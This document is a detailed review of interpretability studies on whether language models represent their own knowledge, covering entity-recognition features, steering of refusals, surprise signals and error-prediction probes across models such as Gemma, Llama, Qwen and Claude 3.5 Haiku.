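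*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* offers similar evidence. Across five models and 12 datasets, the probability of the final answer changed from layer to layer in much the same way whether the model was certain or uncertain. If models used their uncertainty to change how they process a question, one might expect this pattern to differ between the two cases, although the measure would miss any change in processing that didn't affect that probability.

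G. and Lindsey had more success with surprise, which measures how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's previous prediction. If the model had given that token a probability of p, the surprise is −ln p. Steering towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards lower surprise reduced it. They saw the same relationship without steering, by appending tokens of different probability to a fixed text. To a first approximation, the relative change in entropy followed the relative excess of surprise over what the model should have expected:

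(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the token, H′ is the entropy after it, S is the token's surprise, and a and β are fitted constants. Comparing S with H makes sense because a token drawn from the model's own prediction has an average surprise of H. When the model was about to answer in a chat, β was strongly negative, so the model's entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

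Surprise is a more interesting candidate for a metarepresentation than anything known about entropy neurons. It depends on a prediction the model itself made, and steering shows that it affects what the model does next. Each of five chat models also had lower output entropy when reading its own answers than when reading the other four models' answers to the same questions. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in the largest models and close to zero in models with about two billion parameters.

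But the surprise signal has the same ambiguity as the unknown-entity feature. It could represent that the model's prediction was wrong or that the word was unusual, and usually both are true. Steering cannot distinguish these, since becoming less certain is a reasonable response to either. G. and Lindsey also do not know how surprise affects output entropy, and they do not connect it with entropy neurons. If surprise does work through those neurons, they would still only adjust entropy, and the question would be whether the surprise signal is a metarepresentation. Comparing two models on words that only one of them predicts would help show whether the signal tracks prediction errors or unusual words.

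## Do known-entity features represent what the model knows?

Unlike last-layer entropy neurons, the features from the Wilson Brown experiment are in the middle layers, so most of the network's later computation can use them. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that they may be a kind of self-knowledge, a signal of whether the model can recall facts about a person, film, city or song. A simpler possibility is that they mark whether a name is familiar.

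### How researchers found the features

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 entities (players, films, cities and songs) from Wikidata, a free database of facts. They prompted the base versions of Gemma 2, which continue text and were not trained as chatbots, with text such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity known if the model gave at least two correct completions and unknown if it gave none, and discarded entities with exactly one. Some labels are wrong, since a model can guess a city's country from its name, or know a film well but miss the few facts in the test.

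They then recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name, and gave each feature a separation score:

known score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

The unknown score is the same difference with the sign reversed. A feature active on 70 per cent of unknown films and 10 per cent of known ones has an unknown score of 0.6. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. To find features that work for all four types of entity, the researchers compared each feature's lowest score across the types and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. They left out features active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens.

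The researchers selected the features for their correlation with the model's answers, so that correlation is weak evidence about what the features represent. A more informative check used 283 songs released after August 2024, which the researchers give as the models' knowledge cutoff. The table gives the share of these songs on which each feature was active.

| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
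|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features therefore don't seem to track only whether a song exists. They could still track how often its title occurs in the training text. Some of these titles may well occur there, for instance because an older song has the same name. Those occurrences might explain part of the known-entity activity.

Ferrando and colleagues also considered whether the features simply mark tokens to which the model gave a low probability, like the surprise signal in the previous section. In Gemma 2 2B, on ordinary web text, the correlation between feature activity and token probability was 0.07 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity feature. These low correlations are fairly weak evidence against that explanation, because each feature is inactive on more than 99 per cent of tokens and a correlation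 over all of them would be small in any case. Tokens that activate the unknown-entity feature do tend to be somewhat less predictable than average.

### What steering changes

The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined some of them without intervention, and almost all of them, for all four types of entity, when steered with the unknown-entity feature. Steering with random features had no comparable effect. Removing the unknown-entity feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer, and steering with the known-entity feature made them slightly rarer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

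The features came from the base model, but they control refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused an existing mechanism. The base model had therefore learned the distinction before anyone trained it to decline questions, presumably because the distinction helps to predict text. A sentence about a famous film, for example, tends to continue with facts that the model has seen before. This explanation does not require the features to represent the model's own knowledge, although chat training could have given them a new role.

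Steering also affected how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in layers 18 and 20 attend to a name and copy facts about it to the end of the prompt. When the name is Kawhi Leonard, for example, one of them promotes the tokens "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. So the unknown-entity feature cannot represent that these heads have failed to retrieve facts, because it comes before the retrieval and can suppress it. At most it could represent that the retrieval will fail, or that earlier layers have added few facts to the vector at the name.

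Finally, the researchers asked the model directly, "Are you sure you know the movie ...? Answer yes or no." The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with either feature moved the gap between the logits of "Yes" and "No" in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown entities. The same signal can thus influence refusals, fact retrieval and explicit claims to know something, which is the kind of coordinated effect the use test is meant to detect. But all of these results come from steering, some of it far stronger than anything in ordinary processing.

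### Do the features matter at their usual strength?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the central experiment on Gemma 2 2B and then checked whether the features have the same effect at values they reach on ordinary prompts. They reproduced the original findings. On held-out entities, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 per cent.

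Changing the feature by more realistic amounts did much less:

| Change to the unknown-entity feature | Change in questions declined |
|---|---|
| Original steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | +46 points |
| Same activation as under steering, but only at the last token of the name | +12 points |
| Near the top of its natural range, only at the last token of the name | +1.5 points |

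The last change is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the first two rows suggests that much of the original effect came from writing the direction into later tokens. (The first row and the other two come from different sets of 400 questions.)

Che and Li also paired questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. The model declined the unknown ones 28 percentage points more often. If the unknown-entity feature caused this difference, copying its value from the unknown question into the known one should make the model decline the known one too. This reproduced only 12 per cent of the difference, and copying the known-entity feature reproduced 5 per cent. Copying the two features' values from the known question into the unknown one removed 7 and 20 per cent of the difference, respectively. None of these four effects was statistically distinguishable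 from zero. The method can detect an effect, since setting a different direction, which governs whether the model refuses instructions, to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points.

These results don't show that the model ignores the difference between known and unknown names, since several components may carry the same information. A broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names, did better. In Gemma, removing it eliminated 61 per cent of the natural difference in refusals, though installing it reproduced only 27 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing it reproduced 89 per cent, but removing it eliminated only 7 per cent. If anything at this point in Gemma represents what the model knows, it is more likely to be a pattern spread over many features than either of the two published features.

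*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the same model. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones. A different sparse-autoencoder feature was active on 88 per cent of the invented names and on none of the real ones, but amplifying this feature by up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused. Adding the difference between the average activations for invented and real names made the model fabricate more answers.

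Steering does produce some refusals in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, but it may do little more than choose the first words, after which the model continues in whatever way usually follows them. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered the model on questions that it had answered wrongly. Steering along any of three quite different directions made most of the new answers open like refusals, but only about a third of them were refusals. Kazei got the same rate of refusals by forcing the model to begin with the opening words of a refusal, without changing its activations.

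### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Research that Anthropic published in March 2025 on a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, suggests how recognition and refusal are connected. The researchers traced which features contributed to the first word of a reply, and reported that Claude declines to answer by default. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin (an invented name) plays, the model apologised and said that it could not find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the model says that it lacks the information to reply, pushed towards the apology. The ordinary format of a conversation between a user and an assistant was enough to activate these features. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them, and those also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

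When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated more general features for known entities and known answers. These inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". To test this account, the researchers changed the features' activity directly. When they activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the same features in the question about Jordan, its reply sometimes suggested uncertainty. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

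If this account is right, a model can refuse without any signal that detects ignorance. The "can't answer" features are active unless something switches them off, so the model declines to answer about Batkin because it didn't recognize the name. The features that switch the refusal off most need explaining. They could represent that the model knows about Jordan, or just that "Michael Jordan" is a familiar name.

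### Unfamiliar, nonexistent or missing from memory?

The unknown-entity feature could represent at least three things: that a name is unfamiliar, that no such entity exists, or that the model cannot recall facts about the entity. Only the last is clearly a metarepresentation. The table shows when the feature should be active under each reading.

| Case | "This name is unfamiliar" | "No such entity exists" | "I cannot recall facts about this" | Result |
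|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real film about which the model gets every fact wrong | Active | Inactive | Active | Usually active |
| Song released after the cutoff | Active | Inactive | Active | Active on 53–76% |
| "20 Angry Men" | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| "Michael Joordan" | Active | Active | Depends on whether the model treats it as a misspelling | Active |
| Familiar name without any facts | Inactive | Inactive | Active | No direct test |

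The evidence fits worst with the reading that the feature means "no such entity exists". Ferrando and colleagues found the feature using unknown entities from Wikidata, so nearly all of them exist, and the feature would have been wrong about almost all of them under this reading. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who is a real researcher. Models may have a separate signal for names that look invented, which would help explain why activations in the Bielik models differed somewhat between obscure real athletes and invented ones.

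The model's replies are poor evidence for which reading is right, because steering along the same direction can produce replies that suggest different reasons for not answering. Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B during a question about the player Leo Barnhorst. Without steering, the model named a birthplace in Germany. Moderate steering produced a claim to have no access to real-time information. Stronger steering produced a claim that it couldn't find any information about a player of that name, and still stronger steering produced a request for the correct spelling.

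The feature's response to "20 Angry Men" must depend on whether the whole name matches something the model has learned, not just on whether the words are rare. Every word in the title is common, and only the number differs from a famous film's title. A missing match could mean that the name is unfamiliar, that the facts are missing, or both. Testing "Michael Joordan" could distinguish these explanations, since a person would probably take it for a misspelling and could still say a good deal about Jordan. If Gemma also gave correct facts about Jordan when asked about "Joordan", while the feature remained active, the feature would be tracking the unfamiliar spelling rather than an inability to recall facts.

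In a similar experiment, Che and Li asked Gemma about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, for example the genre of the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and the genre of "BFP4F". The known-entity feature was more active on common names. This could reflect familiarity, but it could also reflect how well each name gives access to the facts, because the model was right 11 percentage points more often with the common name. To test whether the feature caused this difference in accuracy, they copied activations at the name from the common-name question into the rare-name one. Copying the whole residual stream recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it. So the feature doesn't give the model access to the facts, though it could still represent that access. To separate that from familiarity, one could look only at pairs where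 the model answers correctly under both names. A feature for familiarity should still be more active on the common name, while a feature for the ability to recall facts should be about equally active on both.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* tested four Bielik models of different sizes on the same 42 famous Polish athletes. In all four, activations separated these athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. But under strict grading, the smallest model got all five sampled answers right for none of the athletes, while the larger ones did so for 2, 10 and 19. Under more lenient grading, the number rose from 6 to 33. If the activations had tracked how reliably each model could state facts, the separation should have been worse in the smallest model. Among the famous athletes, the signal also distinguished correct answers from invented ones poorly. These results favour the view that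 the signal tracks familiarity. However, the separation was close to the maximum, which could hide real differences between the models, and the measure was the overall spread of activity, not a known-entity feature. The smallest model also often identified an athlete correctly and then added achievements that never happened, so it did know something about some of them.

In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied familiarity more directly in Pythia, whose training text is public. They replaced real names with invented ones of similar background and checked samples of both against the training text. Real names typically occurred hundreds of times and invented ones at most a couple of times. Probes distinguished the two with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than two billion parameters. The signal was strongest just before the middle layers, near where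 Ferrando and colleagues found theirs. A familiarity signal is enough to explain this result, because the labels depended on whether a name was real, which largely determined whether the model had read it. When the name was unknown, the models still preferred to complete "was born in" with a specific place over a vague but true phrase such as "his hometown".

Some of this familiarity may not require any processing. Galeone and colleagues found that the length of the input embedding alone separated invented from real names with 83 per cent accuracy. Embeddings are read from a fixed table before the first layer, so the signal exists before the model could have tried to recall anything. This counts against the features on the self-specific information test, although embeddings alone cannot easily explain a case like "20 Angry Men", which is an unusual combination of ordinary words.

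Familiarity is currently the best-supported interpretation of the feature, but it doesn't completely settle whether the feature is a metarepresentation. In ordinary use, "unfamiliar" could mean that a name is rare in text or that it matches nothing in the model's memory. Only the second is about the model's stored representations. The comparison of two models described earlier would help distinguish these possibilities if one model had read about the name and the other had not. The songs released after the cutoff are a first step, but nobody compared the features with those of a model that had read about the songs.

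### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

In a well-known example of an error about a familiar name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features that were active for the question about Michael Jordan were also active here, though more weakly. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer.

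This is a real case of the ambiguity described with the error test. The features were wrong if they mean "I know the answer" but right if they mean "this name is familiar". They were also right if they mean "I can recall facts about this person", because the model did know things about Karpathy, including that he works on deep learning, which made the paper a plausible guess. Only the more specific "I can name a paper by this person" was false.

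Word order limits how specific the content of the Gemma features can be, because activations at one token cannot depend on later tokens. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the known-entity feature is already active at "Men", before the model has any information about whether the question concerns the director, the year or the cast. The feature could represent that the model knows something about the film, but not that it knows who directed it. If the model knows the film but invents its director, the feature is not wrong. The error comes from using a signal about the whole film to settle a question about one fact.

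Such gaps are common. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that language models' knowledge of names grows faster with fame than their knowledge of dates. Texts that mention a famous bridge repeat its name but seldom include the year it opened. Models gave wrong answers to between 37 and 47 per cent of questions about founding years, but to less than 1 per cent of questions about capitals. A signal for familiar names would often fail on questions about founding years, and more training on the same names would not necessarily help.

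Whether a model invents an answer about an unfamiliar name depends partly on the kind of fact requested. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models 15 kinds of question about invented companies, stars, landmarks and other things. For each kind, they fitted a simple linear rule that maps the representation of a real subject to that of the correct answer. The models invented answers instead of declining more often on the kinds of question where this rule worked better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The rule works well for the country of a landmark, for example, and less well for the chief executive of a company. Lu and colleagues suggest that it lets a model produce a plausible answer even for a subject it knows nothing about. The invented names also differed between kinds of question, but the correlation remained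 after controls for their length and how real they looked. A signal that only marks names as unknown cannot explain this pattern.

Refusals can also follow a cue that has little to do with what the model knows. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, some about events after its training and others about obscure earlier facts. The model declined 147 questions, all about later events, and nearly all the questions about later events mentioned a year. It declined none of the questions about obscure earlier facts, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. The date in the question would have been enough to prompt the refusals, so the refusals alone don't show that the model detected gaps in its knowledge.

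The known-entity feature would more clearly be in error if it were active on a name about which the model has no facts. It was active on 6 per cent of the newer songs in Gemma 2 2B and 22 per cent in Gemma 2 9B, but if a song reused an older title, the feature was responding correctly to a familiar name. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of invented names. If known-entity features were active in such cases and the model then invented facts, the result would fit either a false sense of familiarity or a false belief about its own knowledge.

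### The "unknown" feature in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a feature that predicts whether an answer will be wrong. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, and excluded questions it declined to answer. They read its activations just before the answer, at the marker that opens the model's turn, so this feature, unlike the known-entity feature, could reflect the whole question. For each feature, they measured the difference in average activity before correct and incorrect answers, relative to how much that activity varied, and chose the feature whose difference was most consistent across entity types. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73.

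This feature seems to represent unknownness in general, although at first it seems a better candidate for "I don't know the answer" than the entity features. On ordinary web text, it is most active in passages about information that nobody has released or found, including the cause of a fire still under investigation, the condition of a patient that the authorities had not disclosed, and a video-game test on platforms yet to be announced. None of these examples involves a gap specific to the model's knowledge. The feature also raises the logits of tokens associated with things being unknown.

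A general concept can still apply to oneself. People use the same word when they say that the cause of a fire is unknown and that a stranger's name is unknown to them, and the second statement is still about the speaker. The feature might supply the idea of something being unknown while another part of the model specifies to whom. Where the feature is active provides some support for this. A news report states that the cause is under investigation, but a question about who directed an obscure film doesn't say that anything is unknown. If the feature is active on that question, something inside the model must have activated it.

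That something need not represent the model's ignorance. The model may have registered that the film is obscure, or that public sources often lack facts of this kind, both of which concern the world. (The next section covers how much error signals in general depend on the difficulty of the question.) The general concept would become part of a metarepresentation only if the model connected it to its own knowledge, and the experiment did not test for such a connection. The analysis included only questions that the model went on to answer, so the feature's activity was not enough to prevent mistakes.

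Two kinds of question could help separate these readings. The first kind has answers that nobody knows, such as the cause of an unsolved fire, so the model can correctly reply that the cause is unknown. The second kind has answers that are easy to find but that this model never learned. A general feature for unknownness could be active on both kinds. A signal about the model's own missing knowledge should distinguish them, and it should become inactive on the second kind in a version of the model that has learned the answers.

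## Are signals that predict errors about the model or about the question?

Ferrando and colleagues found the "unknown" feature among features that nobody had trained to predict errors. Other researchers do train probes to predict errors, and the success of these probes is a large part of why many people came to believe that language models know when they are wrong. But a probe can use anything that correlates with errors, and the difficulty of the question does so very reliably.

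### The early claim that models know when they are wrong

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model an answer it had proposed and measured the probability the model gave to that answer being true, which they called P(True). They also added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia, P(IK) also helped to tell which arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions a model could answer, although the probabilities were often inaccurate. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint for a maths problem.

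Whether a proposed answer is true is a fact about the world, whoever proposed it, and the models that Kadavath and colleagues studied had no way to distinguish their own text from text that someone else had supplied. P(IK) seems to concern the model, but the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that it might only reflect how hard a question is in general. To check this, they compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's. Training a model on the other's record of successes instead of its own made a small difference.

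Azaria and Mitchell made a stronger claim in the title of a 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they ran true and false statements through two models with about seven billion parameters, trained a small neural network to classify the statements as true or false from the models' activations, and tested it on topics absent from its training data. They also tested statements that a model had generated. The network learned only to separate true statements from false ones, so its success could show that the activations contain information about whether a statement is false, which is different from the model knowing that it is lying.

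In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on four models' answers to questions from ten datasets. Later work typically uses similar methods.

### How to train and score an error probe

A researcher asks a model thousands of questions, compares each answer with a reference, and labels it z = 1 if it is wrong and z = 0 if it is right. The researcher also records the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token. The probe turns h into an estimated probability of error p, and training adjusts the direction w and the constant b to reduce the loss L, averaged over all the answers:

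p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

L = −[z ln p + (1 − z) ln(1 − p)]

The researcher then calculates the probe's AUROC on questions that it hasn't seen.

How well a probe predicts errors depends heavily on which token it is applied to. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right, and Orgad and colleagues found that probes worked best on such tokens. The table shows their results for Mistral 7B, an open model, on trivia questions.

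| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the whole reply | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 |
| Lowest token score within the answer itself | 0.75 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 |

A probe at the end of the question has to predict an answer that doesn't exist yet, and a label based on a single answer can hide how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with a probability of 0.1. If the researcher records only the most likely answer, the label is "right", although the model would get 70 per cent of its sampled answers wrong. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) therefore sampled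 ten answers to each question and used the share of wrong ones as z. On reading-comprehension questions, this raised the AUROC of their probes by 0.005 to 0.048, depending on the model.

A model's error rate on a question is a fact about the model. But a probe trained to predict that rate may rely on activations that represent something else, just as a doctor can predict a patient's health from their postcode.

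### Four things that predict an error

At least four kinds of information in a model's activations could make an error probe work:

| Information | What it concerns | A case that would separate it from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| This question is hard | The question | A question that this model gets wrong and similar models get right |
| The model recalled stored facts about the subject | A process inside the model | A strong but false association |
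| This answer is false | The world | A false answer that somebody else wrote |
| My answer is probably wrong | The model's own answer | An answer the model doubts, compared with the same answer from another source |

A signal that predicts errors might represent "this question is hard", "this statement is false", or "my answer is probably wrong". Only the last is plainly a metarepresentation. A question's difficulty is the same whoever tries to answer it, and a model can represent that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false without representing that it has just made that claim.

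A second model can sometimes detect a false answer just by reading it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found that probes on an observer model can detect when another model's answer isn't supported by its source, without access to the states of the model that wrote the answer.

Recall is a less obvious case because it happens inside the model. But it could leave traces that a probe can use even if nothing in the model represents recall.

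### How much does the question explain?

Kazei compared probes with simple classifiers that had only the question's text and facts such as its length, its subject area and whether it was about something obscure. On 784 factual questions, the activations of Qwen3-1.7B improved the prediction of correct answers by only 2.4 percentage points over the best such classifier. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse. Both differences were within the variation between test runs.

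On two other sets of trivia questions, the activations of Llama 3.2 3B improved the prediction by 21 to 25 points, between 2.2 and 5.7 times the improvement for Qwen. Kazei points out that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had previously answered confidently but wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such training. Such training could strengthen an error signal, but nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without it.

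Beating a classifier of this kind also doesn't show that the probe detects more than the question's difficulty, because the probe could be using better information about the question. For example, the word count of "Who directed *The Third Man*?" contains little information about how famous the film is, whereas a language model's activations probably contain a lot.

One way to control for difficulty is to compare several answers to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with logic puzzles and a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. Given the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in replies that had not yet stated an answer, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 questions, however,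 the token probabilities combined with a few simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe.

Kirin then paired right and wrong replies to the same question from this second set. The probe gave the right reply a better score in 74 per cent of 73 pairs. The question's difficulty cannot explain this, because it is the same within each pair. But a separate language model, trained to predict success from the same 48 tokens of text, did about as well, so much of the information was available in the text of the reasoning.

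### Probes on the model itself and on other models

The best comparison for a probe on one model is a probe on another model of similar ability, because both have learned a lot about which subjects are famous and which problems are hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this comparison on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K).

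To predict when Llama would be right, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations at the last token of the question. They trained other probes on Gemma's and Qwen's activations at the same point, still using Llama's successes and failures as labels. They also tried an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and does not answer questions. If Llama's activations contain information about its chances of being right that other models do not extract from the question, the probe on Llama should do better than all the others.

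On the full sets of questions, Llama and Qwen had no advantage in predicting their own success on factual questions, and none of the three models had one on maths. Gemma had a small advantage on factual questions, but its activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so its advantage could come from better information about the questions.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the maths problems. Even if Gemma's activations perfectly revealed whether Gemma would answer correctly and contained no other information, a probe could use them to predict Llama's success on factual questions with about 80 per cent accuracy. The full test therefore can't distinguish models that have no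 information about their own chances of success from models that have such information but can be predicted nearly as well from each other's.

The researchers therefore tested the probes again on only the questions where one model was right and the other was wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned the rule that Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds. This time, probes on a model's own activations did better than probes on another model's activations on all three factual sets for all three models, but not on maths. The researchers then ran a further comparison that included a larger model, Qwen 3 32B. For that comparison, the table shows how much higher the AUROC was for a model's own activations than for those of the best other model, averaged over layers.

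| Model whose success the probes predicted | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Mintaka | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.034 | +0.025 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.022 | +0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

All the advantages on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were statistically significant, but on Mintaka only Llama's was.

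Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5 per cent. This does not mean five points of AUROC. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the model's own activations close:

share closed = (AUROC from own activations − AUROC from other model) / (1 − AUROC from other model)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference was 0.034 and the share was 6.8 per cent. These imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best other model and 0.53 for Gemma itself. At the layers where the advantage was largest, the figures are about 0.48 and 0.56. So on the questions that separate the models, even a model's own activations predict errors only slightly better than guessing. Error probes do well on ordinary tests mostly because they use information that several models share.

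Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers selected the questions, and not from an especially informative state in Llama. Gemma is right on these questions exactly when Llama is wrong, so any information in Gemma's activations about Gemma's own success makes a probe on those activations worse at predicting Llama's. Even then, the activations must contain something specific to each model, because information about general difficulty would help both probes equally.

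This specific information seems to come from memory. On factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive from about layers 10 to 15, and then grew, which fits the idea that models gradually retrieve facts about a subject as they process it. The researchers also reduced each question to its names and nouns, as in "This text discusses [a film] and [a director]", and trained probes on the model's response to that text. On factual questions, these probes kept 54 to 75 per cent of the original above-chance performance, depending on the dataset. Like the known-entity features, much of the error signal must therefore reflect the subjects a question mentions rather than what the question asks about them.

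The lack of an advantage in maths is harder to interpret. The models had at most 32 tokens to answer factual questions, so they had to retrieve the fact almost at once. For maths, they could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, but the probes measured their activations before they wrote any of it. At that point, a model may have no specific information about whether it will succeed, because it hasn't yet chosen a method or made a mistake. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the structure of a maths problem determines how hard it is for every model, but their experiment doesn't test what happens once a model has started working on the problem.

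### Information that is specific to a model but not about it

The factual result satisfies the self-specific information test, if only narrowly. It doesn't show that any of the activations are about the model.

A student's history notes might omit the Congress of Vienna or give the wrong date for it, so they would predict which exam questions that student gets wrong better than another student's notes would. The notes are specific to the student, but they are still about history and need not include any remarks about how well the student knows it.

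A language model's first-order states could give it the same kind of advantage. Suppose one model learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia and another learned the common mistake that it is Sydney. When they are asked for the capital, each has begun to retrieve its own answer by the end of the question. The difference in their activations helps predict which model will be right, but the content is about Australia in both. Different names will also be familiar to each model because they were trained on different texts, but as the previous section explained, familiarity alone would not show whether a state is about the model.

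So we would expect a model's own activations to have an advantage if the model represented its chances of being right, but also if it merely had beliefs of its own. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to find a state that is separate from the retrieved facts and varies with how reliable they are. Ashuach and colleagues did not look for one. They describe their evidence as correlational and propose steering as a next step.

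### True and false recall look similar

If error probes respond mainly to memory, they should fail when a model remembers something false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested this by dividing errors into two groups. In an associated error, the model relies on a strong link between the subject and a wrong answer. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because Obama's name often appears near "Chicago". In an unassociated error, the model has learned little about the subject and produces a plausible answer, such as "Portland" for the birthplace of an obscure person.

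To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Among 12,293 completions by Llama 3 8B, there were 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers:

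| Signal in Llama 3 8B | AUROC for unassociated errors | AUROC for associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes still did better than chance on associated errors, so the activations contain some information that page views and answer probabilities don't. But the probes lost most of their predictive power. A test set made up mostly of unassociated errors would hide this weakness. Associated errors are also more common for famous subjects, where users may be less likely to check the answer.

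This works as a cue test because weak recall is the usual cue that an answer is wrong, and associated errors are wrong answers without that cue. A signal that meant "this answer is false" or "my answer is wrong" should remain on these errors, while a signal that recall had failed should disappear. The results are much closer to the second pattern. Some similarity to correct recall follows from the definition, since the researchers selected associated errors for their dependence on the subject. The probes at the subject's name and at the last token provide more independent evidence, because the sorting did not use those activations directly.

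Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. After training to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, Llama declined 82 per cent of new questions of that kind. It declined only 28 per cent of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 per cent it declined of questions it had previously answered correctly. Even after training on associated errors, it declined only 33 per cent of new questions of that kind. If the model had a general signal for being wrong, it should have been fairly easy to train it to refuse in response to that signal.

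A defender of metarepresentation could reply that the signal means "I remember this". People are often confident about false memories, and their confidence is still about their own memory. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but the probes could have worked without any such state. When Llama recalled facts about a subject, correctly or not, its activations at the last token became very different from one question to the next (by layer 25, their average cosine similarity was about 0.2). In unassociated errors, little information from the subject reached the last token, and the activations stayed more alike (about 0.5). A probe can detect that an activation belongs to this more similar group even if nothing in the model registers that recall has failed.

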